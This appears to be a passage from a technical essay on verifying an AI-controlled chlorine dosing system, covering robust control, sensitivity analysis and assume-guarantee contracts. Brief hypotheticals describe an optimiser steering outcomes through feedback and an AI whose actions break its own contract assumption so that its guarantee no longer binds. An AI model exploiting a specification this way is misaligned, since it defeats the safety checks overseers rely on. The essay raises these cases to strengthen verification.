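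But "doing nothing" has to be defined. If the AI system stops dosing and there are no disturbances, the chlorine falls from 1.0 to 0.125 in three steps and the water becomes unsafe. Suppose the yearly chance of an outbreak is 30 percent without chlorine, 1 percent under human operators and 20 percent under the AI system. The AI system is safer than doing nothing but far worse than the operators it replaced, so their record would be a much better baseline. Doing nothing also doesn't always count as merely allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a related case in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate if you stay still.

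Another proposed escape from paralysis is to accept any action that leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as before. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more deaths among the patients inside. They think a town shouldn't buy this ambulance, even though it may give everyone there a better chance of survival. The same objection applies to a specification that limits the total probability of death, since it would approve the purchase. Designers who disagree with that result could add a separate rule against direct, foreseeable harm, such as running people over, which would be narrow enough to still allow driving to the supermarket.

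The verifier also needs the right method of comparison when it has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the chance of a flood is somewhere between 1 and 5 percent because the climate is uncertain, and the plant doesn't affect that chance. If the verifier compares the worst case with the plant to the best case without it, the plant appears to raise the chance of a flood by as much as 4 percentage points. If it compares the two options under each possible climate, the difference is always zero. The second method is sound only if the plant doesn't affect the climate, which is a claim about the world outside the model.

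### When unknown effects don't cancel

A small bias can matter much more than a large number of random effects. If an action has a million remote effects of one unit each, and each is equally likely to help or harm, the total is typically about 800 units from zero. If 51 percent of the effects are harmful, the expected result is 20,000 units of net harm. The staff at one plant might never notice such a bias, but thousands of plants running the same AI system would repeat it.

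Changing the rules of a system is also different from disturbing its current state. In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (Lorenz, 1965), the simulated weather was periodic with Lorenz's first choice of constants and irregular with later ones. Continued disturbances can change a system's statistics even if they have no overall direction. Palmer shows that adding random noise to Lorenz's three-equation model makes the system stay longer in each of its two main patterns, because the noise disrupts the narrow routes between them. A pump that runs every day may act more like this noise than like a single flap of a butterfly's wings, which changes only the starting point.

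At a *tipping point*, a small push can move a system into a different long-term pattern. Suppose a lake turns from clear to choked with algae once its phosphate level passes 30 units, and stays that way for decades. An extra 0.2 from the plant does almost nothing when the level is 20, but it ruins the lake when the level is 29.9, and no equally likely push in the other direction offsets that harm. If the engineers don't know the threshold, they can't infer much about the next discharge from a record of harmless ones.

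The cancelling argument is weakest when an optimiser chooses the outputs, because it may choose them for their remote effects. If an AI system picks one message out of a million because it predicts that readers will respond in a certain way, the opposite response is no longer equally likely.

Under Lorenz's rule, a series of tiny choices can have a large effect. If M is exactly 2/3, it stays there, but the rule doubles any small departure at each step. Suppose a controller waits until M comes within 0.001 of 2/3, which takes about 500 steps on average, and then corrects each departure before it grows. It can hold M near 2/3 indefinitely with nudges no larger than 0.001. If values between 0.6 and 0.7 are harmful, the harm occurs almost all the time instead of 10 percent of the time. Random nudges of the same size would leave that figure at about 10 percent. Engineers would therefore need to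 limit what the system can do through feedback as well as the size of each output.

The unpredictability of the weather offers some protection, since an optimiser that can't predict how today's output will affect a particular storm next year can't choose the output for that effect. But the optimiser can still measure what happens and adjust its later outputs, and in markets or conversations it may get new feedback every few seconds.

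### Effects nobody has thought of

For complex cases, Greaves explores *imprecise credences*, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose that, across the functions in the engineers' set, unlisted effects change the yearly chance of serious illness by anything from −3 to +3 percentage points. The middle of that range is zero, but a verifier that requires the increase to stay below 1 point under every function must reject the system. With the AI system as the baseline, it would also have to reject a return to human operators.

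DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people trying to do the most good overall are in this position. They are *unaware* of many possible futures, meaning they haven't thought of them at all, so he proposes a version of expected value that accounts for these futures. In a 2026 essay also called *Cluelessness*, he argues that the resulting values are too imprecise to compare. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another based on its total consequences.

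The argument is still in dispute. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited replies through an essay competition offering up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. One entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that DiGiovanni's first premise is about what a better-informed judge would expect, and that we might reach that judge's verdict indirectly.

An indirect method is easier to find for the water plant, because the specification can concern illness in particular towns over a year instead of all consequences for everyone. Suppose regulators choose 1,000 towns at random to use the AI system and 1,000 to keep their human operators. If about 2 percent of towns have an outbreak each year, the trial can measure the difference in outbreak rates between the two groups to within about 1.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. That difference includes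 the effects of causes nobody has listed, as long as they lead to outbreaks within the year and don't spread between the groups. The trial would include lead poisoning only if the regulators measured it, and it would miss damage that takes ten years to appear.

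## How much unmodelled feedback can a verified controller tolerate?

A randomised trial reveals harmful feedback only after some towns have lived with it. Engineers who work on *robust control*, the design of controllers that keep working when the model is partly wrong, try to limit feedback beforehand. They can't model every response to a controller's output, so they ask how strong a response would have to be to do damage.

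They treat the world as two blocks joined in a loop. One block is the known system, and the other is everything outside the model that reacts to it. At the water plant, the known block is the chlorine equation, and the unknown block might be the iron pipes, which react with the chlorine. Engineers call such left-out responses *unmodelled dynamics*.

They assume very little about the unknown block beyond a limit on its *gain*, the largest ratio of output size to input size. Lecture notes from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH) apply the same idea to a constant, a matrix or a nonlinear system. If the pipes have a gain of 0.1, they never add or remove more than a tenth of the highest chlorine level so far. The disturbance w in the plant's model has a fixed limit of 0.3, whereas the pipes' reaction can grow with the chlorine level.

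### The small-gain theorem

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) examined the parts of a feedback loop separately to show that the loop stays bounded, without assuming that the parts are linear or constant over time. The central result is the *small-gain theorem*, which guarantees that the signals in the loop stay bounded if the product of the two parts' gains is below 1.

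The proof is short. Let X be the largest output of the known system up to some time, and D the largest output of the unknown block. Suppose the known system's output would never exceed a without the feedback, and that its gain is g. If the unknown block has gain δ, then

X ≤ a + gD and D ≤ δX.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives X ≤ a + gδX. If gδ is below 1, this rearranges to

X ≤ a / (1 − gδ).

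The bound is the same however long the system runs. A signal of size 1 has a size of at most gδ after one trip round the loop, at most (gδ)² after two, and so on. The sum of these maximum sizes is finite only if gδ is below 1.

"Size" here means the largest value a signal reaches. Control engineers often use the square root of the sum of its squared values instead, and the same proof works with that measure. The largest value suits the water plant because its specification limits the chlorine at every step.

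### An unknown reaction in the pipes

With an unknown pipe reaction d(t), the plant's equation becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5 + w(t) + d(t),

where the size of d(t) is at most δ times the largest x so far. The verifier has to allow every d within that limit. If X is the highest level, then X ≤ 0.5X + 0.5 + 0.3 + δX, and so

X ≤ 1.6 / (1 − 2δ).

This is the small-gain bound with a = 1.6 and g = 2. The known system's gain is 2 because an extra 1 at every step eventually raises the chlorine by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. By similar reasoning, the lowest level is at least 2(0.2 − δX). Both bounds assume that the chlorine starts between them.

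| δ | Chlorine stays below | Chlorine stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.056 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | no useful bound |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | no useful bound |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | no useful bound |
| 0.5 | no bound | no useful bound |

The loop stays bounded for any δ below 0.5, but the guarantee for the upper limit of 4.0 holds only up to δ = 0.3, and the guarantee for the lower limit of 0.2 only up to about δ = 0.056. At this lower value of δ, the reaction can remove 0.1 per step. Added to the ordinary disturbance of 0.3, this gives a total of 0.4, which is enough to bring the plant down to its lower limit.

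Stability is therefore much weaker than safety. It means only that the chlorine level has some finite limit, which could be 8.0, twice the legal maximum. In the earlier example, the pipe walls removed an extra 0.15 per step. If the chlorine level has been as high as 1.6, this removal corresponds to a gain of about 0.09, and the water is unsafe even though the loop is stable.

An engineer who knows only the gain can't raise the limit of 0.5. If the reaction added half the current level at each step, the equation would become x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 + w(t), and the chlorine would keep rising by at least 0.2 per step. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the unknown block can be nonlinear or change over time.

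Other controllers can tolerate more unmodelled feedback. A constant dose of 1.05 raises the safe δ from 0.056 to about 0.16, but doubles the usual chlorine level. The AI system does better if it responds to the sensor, subtracting half of any excess over 1.0 from the dose and adding half of any shortfall. This cancels the chlorine left over from the previous step, so the known system's gain falls from 2 to 1 and the plant stays safe up to a δ of about 0.28.

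A stronger correction can make deviations grow. Suppose the AI system changes the dose by k times the deviation from 1.0. In the model, the deviation dies away for any positive k below 1.5. If the sensor reading is one step old, a delay the model omits, the deviation dies away only if k is below 1. At k = 1.2, deviations shrink by 30 percent per step in the model, but at the real plant they turn into swings that grow by about 10 percent per step.

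### Stability proofs that failed

An *adaptive controller* changes its own settings as it runs, so it can turn up its corrections in this way without anyone deciding that it should. By around 1980, researchers had proved several such controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's exact *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of successive lags between the controller's action and its effect. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what could happen when that assumption failed.

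In control engineers' notation, the designer's model in their main example was 2/(s+1), a system that settles at twice its input, with a response time of about a second. The simulated system was

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is a lag of a fraction of a second. The controller's output was u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where y is the measured output and r is the command. It adjusted k_y and k_r to make y follow r in the way the designer wanted. In the model, the loop stays stable however negative k_y becomes. With the extra lag, the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

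| Command | Disturbance | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 seconds | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 seconds | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 seconds | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 seconds | unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | 1,120 seconds | unstable |

In the runs with a disturbance, the output could appear to settle for minutes while k_y kept drifting. The controller changes each setting at a rate equal to the error multiplied by another signal in the loop. If both contain sine waves of the same frequency, in step, with amplitudes a and c, their product averages ac/2 instead of zero. After t seconds the setting has moved by act/2, although the error never grew. Rohrs and colleagues prove that this adjustment step has infinite gain, so the small-gain theorem can't be used to prove stability, however small the gain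 of the rest of the loop. A weaker disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause it.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reported that disturbances of a few millionths caused instability, but other researchers found errors in the simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in a report with the same title as the 1985 paper, corrected the size of the effect and still concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. The 1985 paper limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and accepts their use where a known stable backup controller can take over.

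Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, offered a different explanation in a reply printed after the paper. With a constant command of 2.0, the output is right whenever k_y and k_r add up to 0.5. The starting values of −0.65 and 1.14 nearly meet this condition, and −17 and 17.5 meet it exactly. Nothing in the data distinguishes these pairs, so a disturbance can push the settings along the line between them until the loop fails. Åström recommended using commands that vary slowly, and strongly enough to reveal both settings, or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative commands help, but noted that the fast wave that destabilised their system already passed the usual test for being informative.

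### The repairs, and what they assume

Researchers responded with what became *robust adaptive control*. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, presents modified adjustment rules as a way to handle both disturbances and a plant that isn't in the designer's set of models. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) lists the common ones. A *dead zone* stops the adjustment when the error is small enough to be noise. *σ-modification* pulls the settings back towards a default value. *Projection* keeps them inside a fixed range. Each has a drawback. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that σ-modification leaves an error whose size depends on the parameter the controller doesn't know, so the designer can't calculate it in advance.

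Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, applied projection to the system on which the earlier controllers had failed. They stopped k_y at −16.7, just short of the limit of about −17, and proved that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded command. When they removed the cap in a simulation, the system became unstable again.

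Choosing −16.7 as the cap on k_y required knowing the supposedly unmodelled lag. The 1985 paper also simulated a slower, less damped lag, for which the loop becomes unstable at a k_y of about −4.4, so a cap of −16.7 would have given no protection. The proof's bound is also much too loose to serve as a safety limit. With the proof's constants, it is more than 20 million times the largest command, while in one simulation the output never strayed more than 1 from its target.

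### Saying more about the unknown block

A gain limit allows the pipes at the water plant to do things that real pipes can't, such as creating chlorine. Suppose the engineers know that the walls only remove chlorine, and never more than a fraction δ of the current level. Then d lies between −δx and 0, which is the same as

d(d + δx) ≤ 0.

The lowest possible level is now 0.2/(0.5 + δ), so the plant stays safe up to a δ of 0.5 instead of 0.056. An inequality of this type, built from squares and products of a block's input and output, is called a *quadratic constraint*. An *integral quadratic constraint* applies to a running total over time, which lets engineers describe effects such as delays.

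Another method is to divide the unknown part into several blocks. Suppose the town has two separate pipe networks. A single block would let high chlorine in the northern pipes use up chlorine in the southern ones, but two blocks rule this out. Engineers call this *structured uncertainty* and use a quantity called the *structured singular value* to measure how much of it a loop can tolerate. *dkpy* (2025), which describes a software package for such calculations, notes that the results are less conservative than those for a single unstructured block. According to *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014), computing the value exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for all large problems. Programs therefore compute upper and lower bounds, and a proof can rely on the upper one.

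All this extra tolerance depends on further claims about the outside world. The walls in the earlier example removed 0.15 per step whatever the chlorine level. Once the level fell below 0.3, they would remove more than half of the chlorine each step, breaking the constraint for δ = 0.5. The proof would then no longer apply, and the chlorine could settle at 0.1.

### Certificates for neural networks

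A neural network is awkward for these methods because it is itself a large nonlinear block. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) describes the network's individual units with quadratic constraints and covers unmodelled dynamics and delays with integral quadratic constraints. The calculation grows with the number of units. Engineers can instead summarise the whole network by one gain and apply the small-gain theorem, which is fast but discards most of what they know about the network.

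In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) developed a method between these two. They tested it on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft, partly controlled by a neural network, as it docks with another. Each of its two thrust channels could be wrong by up to 5 percent. For how much a thrust disturbance could be amplified in the craft's position and speed, the full analysis gave a bound of 1.15, the best small-gain analysis gave 1.79, and their method gave 1.23. On a separate test problem, the full analysis ran out of memory at 80 layers, while their method handled 5,000. They also proved that a system can pass this kind of test without ever settling at a fixed point.

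Much of the conservatism in older certificates comes from describing the known parts of the system loosely. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) tests neural controllers that balance a simulated pendulum while an unknown block adds or removes up to 25 percent of the control torque. A standard method using quadratic constraints for everything certified a set of starting angles and speeds with an area of 0.80. Keeping those constraints for the unknown block but analysing the known physics directly raised the area to 6.0 for the same controller. Training the controller and its certificate together raised it to 8.1, about ten times the area from the standard method, without assuming any more about the unknown block. The larger region took about two hours of computing instead of two seconds.

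Other researchers build the limit into the controller. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) describes networks whose gain stays below a chosen value regardless of what they learn, and *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) trains networks to keep a required margin. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) allows a controller to change while it runs only if the new version meets a condition on its gain. This restriction addresses the kind of drift seen in the 1980s.

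A more accurate model doesn't always let a controller tolerate more unmodelled feedback. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller stays stable if the unmodelled part of the plant is below a threshold. A larger neural network may fit the plant more closely and so leave less unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold. How these two effects balance is an open question.

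### Where the number comes from

The small-gain theorem replaces a model of the outside world with one number, so the water company can use it without knowing the chemistry of its pipes. But the theorem can't show that δ is below 0.056, so somebody has to show that separately.

The gain is hard to measure because the limit has to hold for every input the system might produce. In the 1985 example, a test at one wave per minute would have shown the extra lag changing the response by only about 1.4 percent. At 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half waves per second, the difference is 113 percent. At the water plant, the dangerous feedback is more likely to be slow, and a month of tests can't show how the pipe walls will react after a year of new doses. Statisticians face a similar problem when they ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result. The engineers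 can write their figure for δ into the proof as an environment assumption so that others can check it, but the assumption could still be false.

The theorem also covers only effects that feed back through the loop. Lead has no noticeable effect on the chlorine, so a block containing lead has a gain of practically zero, and the plant easily meets the theorem's condition however much lead comes out of the taps.

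## How strong would an omitted variable have to be to overturn the conclusion?

Statisticians have a counterpart to the small-gain theorem called *sensitivity analysis*. They calculate how strong a hidden variable would have to be to reverse a conclusion drawn from data, then ask whether a variable that strong could plausibly exist.

The method began with an argument about smoking. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Such a gene would be a *confounder*, a common cause that could link smoking to cancer even if smoking were harmless. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, first published in 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009) replied that to explain the whole difference, the gene would have to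 be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

To see why, suppose that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer and only people with the gene get the disease. If 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have the gene, smokers get the disease nine times as often. If people without the gene sometimes get the disease too, the ratio falls below nine. So the gene can't make the ratio of cancer rates larger than the ratio of how common the gene is in the two groups.

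Fisher was partly right. Zhang and Small (2026) report in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that researchers later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. But among people who smoked the same amount, those with two copies had 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. That is far too little to explain the association, so the 1959 argument against a genetic explanation was correct, even though nobody had yet identified the gene.

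### The E-value

Cornfield's argument limits how unevenly the gene is spread but allows its effect on cancer to be as large as anyone likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit both. Suppose a hidden variable is a times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by b. It can then inflate the ratio between smokers' and non-smokers' risk by a factor of at most

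B = ab / (a + b − 1).

The worst case occurs when every smoker has the gene and a fraction 1/a of non-smokers do. If the risk without the gene is r, the smokers' risk is br and the non-smokers' average risk is r(a + b − 1)/a. Dividing the smokers' risk by the non-smokers' gives B. A gene that is twice as common among smokers and doubles the risk can therefore inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 4/3.

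VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce this to one number, the *E-value*, by setting a and b equal. To explain away a risk ratio RR, both must be at least

RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

One early study found a risk ratio of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer, which gives an E-value of 10.73 + √(10.73 × 9.73), or about 20.9. Even a gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10.73 would leave smokers with 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers.

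A result can be statistically strong and still have a low E-value. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a finding that breastfed children get leukaemia less often. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference, but the E-value is only 1.8, so a fairly weak omitted variable could explain it.

### Matched pairs

In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for studies that match similar people. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, explain it with a 1964 study that paired 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one of the two people died of lung cancer, the smoker in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12.

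If smoking were harmless and the pairs were otherwise alike, these deaths would resemble 122 tosses of a fair coin, which would almost never give 110 heads. *Rosenbaum's bounds* allow a hidden variable to multiply the odds that one person in a pair is the smoker by up to Γ. In the worst case, the person more likely to smoke is always the one who dies, and the coin lands heads with probability Γ/(1 + Γ). When Γ is 5.6, that probability is about 85 percent. Such a coin gives 110 or more heads about 6 percent of the time, so the result is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

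For a gene, the worst case would mean that everyone who died had it and none of their partners did. Lin and colleagues also consider a gene that each person has with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. Γ must then reach 14.5 to overturn the finding. This milder assumption is reasonable for genes, because the known variants raise the risk only modestly. It is harder to justify for an AI system that searches for high-scoring outputs, since the search may favour outputs with harms that the score does not measure.

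### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden variable's strength by how much variation it explains. Their example is a survey of people in Darfur, Sudan, whose villages had come under attack. People injured in the attacks favoured peace more, even after the researchers adjusted for village, gender, age and other variables. Injury explained 2.2 percent of the variation in attitudes that those variables left unexplained, a figure called its *partial R²*.

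Suppose a hidden variable explains a share r of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes. It can reduce the estimated effect to zero if r/√(1 − r) is at least f, where f² is injury's partial R² divided by one minus itself. Solving for r gives the *robustness value*,

½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Here f² is 0.022/0.978, or 0.0225, and the robustness value is about 13.9 percent. An omitted variable that explained 7.6 percent of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

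Whether 13.9 percent is a lot depends on the study, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with the strength of a measured variable, which is called *benchmarking*. They chose gender because the attackers knew little about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12 percent of the variation in attitudes and 1 percent of the variation in injury, and would leave 77 percent of the estimated effect. A hidden variable three times as strong would leave 32 percent, though the result might no longer be statistically significant.

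Comparing a hidden variable with a measured one needs care, because leaving out the hidden variable can also distort the measured one's apparent strength. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect, along with a measured and a hidden variable that were exactly alike. Leaving out the hidden variable produced a false effect of 0.5. When they adjusted for a hidden variable as strong as the measured one, simple benchmarking still gave an effect of 0.31, while their corrected method gave the right answer of zero.

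Different measures of strength can also lead to different verdicts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) describes many ways to define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables, each of which leads to a different check. *confoundvis* (2026), which describes a software package, reports an E-value of 1.70 and a robustness value of 6.2 percent for the same medical estimate, but these numbers alone are not enough to judge whether the estimate is safe to believe.

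### Numbers without a comparison

Many researchers report the threshold without comparing it to plausible confounders. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found that only 19 of 87 papers reporting E-values related them to the strength of confounders expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so E-values seem to have had little influence on their judgement.

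VanderWeele and Mathur's reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), accepts that people misuse the measure. It asks researchers to name likely hidden variables, compare the E-value with the strength of measured variables, and report it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. It notes that 52 of 69 similar papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. This is a fair defence of using E-values, but the useful part of the advice is the comparison with measured variables, which takes knowledge of the subject.

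Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, raise a more technical problem. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether those who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. The risk ratio was 1.15 after adjusting for 14 variables and 1.24 without adjustment, so leaving out all 14 made little difference. But they calculated the combined strength of the 14 omitted variables as 9.93 for the link with painkillers and 261 for the link with diagnoses, both far above the unadjusted E-value of 1.79.

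The numbers are this large because the method compares the most and least dangerous combinations of hidden variables, even if hardly anyone has them. Ten independent variables that each raise a risk by half can together raise it by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. So the combined effect of hidden variables can far exceed an E-value without overturning the result. A safety engineer may be able to tolerate such false alarms, but she also has to compare the threshold with the combined effect of all the hidden variables, since several modest ones may together overturn a result that none could overturn alone.

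*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) applies language models to Cornfield's argument and the E-value. The E-value takes one line of arithmetic to compute, so language models could probably help most by suggesting hidden variables and finding published estimates of their strength.

### A template for a safety claim

Using the same approach, engineers could include in a safety claim the bound they have proved, how strong an outside influence would have to be to break it, and the strongest known influence as a benchmark.

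At the water plant, an omitted influence can be weaker and still overturn the claim if it lasts longer. Suppose the chlorine starts at its usual level of 1.0 and something removes w at each step. After two steps the level is 1 − 1.5w, because half of the first loss carries over. It reaches the safe floor of 0.2 when w is 0.53. If the loss continues indefinitely, 0.4 per step is enough. The leaf storm removed 0.6 for two steps, and the pipe walls together with the ordinary disturbance can remove 0.45 indefinitely. Both exceed their thresholds, so the claim fails.

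Raising the dose from 0.5 to 1.05 moves the usual level to 2.1 and gives a stronger claim.

| Part of the claim | Plant with a dose of 1.05 |
|---|---|
| Bound proved | Chlorine stays between 1.5 and 2.7 if disturbances stay within 0.3 |
| Loss that would bring it to the safe floor | 1.27 per step for two steps, or 0.95 per step indefinitely |
| Strongest known loss | 0.6 per step for two steps, or 0.45 per step indefinitely |

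To overturn the conclusion, an outside influence would now have to be about twice as strong as the strongest known one of the same duration. The known influences could also coincide. If the pipe walls and ordinary disturbances had already lowered the chlorine to 1.2 when a leaf storm began, the storm would lower it to 0.75, which is still safe.

Regulators can understand this claim without following the proof, and a critic has to suggest an influence strong enough to overturn the conclusion. But because the factor of two isn't a probability, the engineers would still have to estimate how likely a stronger influence is, and allow separately for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

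A company that has only records of outbreaks can make a similar claim. Suppose 2 percent of towns have an outbreak each year, whether they chose to use the AI system or kept human operators. The specification allows the AI system to raise the risk by at most 50 percent. If the towns that chose it were safer to begin with, the equal rates could hide an increase. The E-value for a hidden increase of 50 percent is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. Suppose the strongest variable the company has measured is the use of river water, which is 1.5 times as common in towns with human operators and doubles the risk. A hidden variable of that strength could conceal an increase of at most 20 percent, which is too small to overturn the claim.

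### Why the benchmarks can mislead

Benchmarks are reliable only if unknown variables resemble known ones. Before anyone recorded a leaf storm, the largest known loss at the original plant might have been 0.3 per step. A threshold of 0.4 would have looked a third higher than necessary, but the storm would still have overturned the claim.

Zhang and Small describe a failure of this kind in medicine. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 dying cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who didn't. Those who took it lived about 210 days on average, compared with 50 for the rest. Even at the cautious end of the confidence interval, hidden variables would have had to account for a difference of 100 days. That seemed like a lot, but the study had left out the stage of the disease and where it had spread. Doctors had also apparently classified the vitamin C patients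 as terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

The vitamin C study lacked variables that any cancer specialist would have thought of. Some critics of E-values consider unsuspected variables a much smaller danger. Sjölander and Greenland quote MacLehose and colleagues, who see no history in epidemiology of plausible findings "being completely refuted by the belated discovery of previously unsuspected confounders". If they are right, researchers who have measured the obvious variables can put some trust in benchmarks. Engineers have less reason to trust them, because a new AI system may act in ways that earlier records don't cover. At the plant, the figure of 0.15 for chlorine lost to the pipe walls comes from the old dose, and the walls might take up more at the new one.

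The strength of a variable also can't be measured from data in which it doesn't vary. The trial included only districts with new pipes, so even a high E-value would not have revealed the risk of extending the treatment to homes with old pipes.

For rare disasters, the data may be too sparse for this comparison. With 1,000 towns in each group and 20 outbreaks in each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.85. Even without a hidden variable, the AI system could be raising the risk by 85 percent. For the conclusion to withstand a hidden variable as strong as river water, the company would need about 150 outbreaks in each group. For a disaster that strikes one town in 10,000 each year, that would take about 1.5 million town-years of records in each group.

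Finally, a sensitivity analysis applies only to the outcome that somebody chose to measure, so even an extremely high E-value for outbreaks is no evidence about lead in the water.

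## How can a verified component state what it needs from its surroundings?

At the original dose, a lasting loss of 0.4 per step lowers the plant's chlorine to the safe floor. Engineers can state that threshold as a condition of use, which tells installers how much chlorine the river and pipes may remove. This condition is the environment assumption A in a *contract*, a pair (A, G), where G is a guarantee that holds in every environment satisfying A.

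Contracts come from attempts to prove facts about programs that run at the same time. A program that runs alone can be specified by what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends. That is not enough if another program can change shared data halfway through. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) deals with programs that communicate only by messages, and specifies each one by a pair of assertions. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones) also covers programs that share storage. In its approach, now known as rely-guarantee reasoning, each program's specification limits what other programs may change and what the program itself may change.

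Car and aircraft makers had a commercial reason to want contracts, since they assemble parts from many suppliers and need to know who is responsible for what. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) worked out the mathematics for a European project on this problem. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018), a book-length survey, covers this kind of contract and several others.

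### Contracts as sets of histories

Call one complete history of all the variables a *run*. For the plant, a run is a sequence of chlorine levels together with a sequence of disturbances. A and G are both sets of runs, and so is the component M, which consists of the runs it allows. M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, every run that both the component and the assumption allow also meets the guarantee. In the plant's original proof, the assumption A contains the runs that start between 0.4 and 1.6 and have disturbances between −0.3 and 0.3. The guarantee G contains the runs in which chlorine stays between 0.2 and 4.0.

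A supplier can safely replace a component with one that assumes less and guarantees more. Formally, the new contract (A′, G′) refines the old one if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. A controller that tolerates disturbances down to −0.5 and keeps the chlorine above 0.3 will work wherever the old one did.

The definition has a loophole, because a component satisfies its contract even if its assumption fails. Suppose the AI system's own doses alter the pipe walls until the disturbance w reaches −0.45. The run is then outside A, so the contract holds however low the chlorine falls. Benveniste and colleagues distinguish the variables a component controls from those its surroundings control, but the river and the dosing both affect w. A buyer should therefore ask for separate evidence that the component can't break its own assumption.

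To combine two components, engineers first add to each guarantee all the runs that violate its assumption. The combined contract is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G,

where ¬G means all the runs outside G. The second formula lets one component meet another's needs. Suppose the company buys a filter that keeps the disturbance within 0.3 as long as the river carries less than a stated load of leaves. The filter's guarantee takes care of the controller's assumption about disturbances, so the combined contract only needs the limit on leaves. Nobody can sign a contract on behalf of the river, so that limit remains an assumption.

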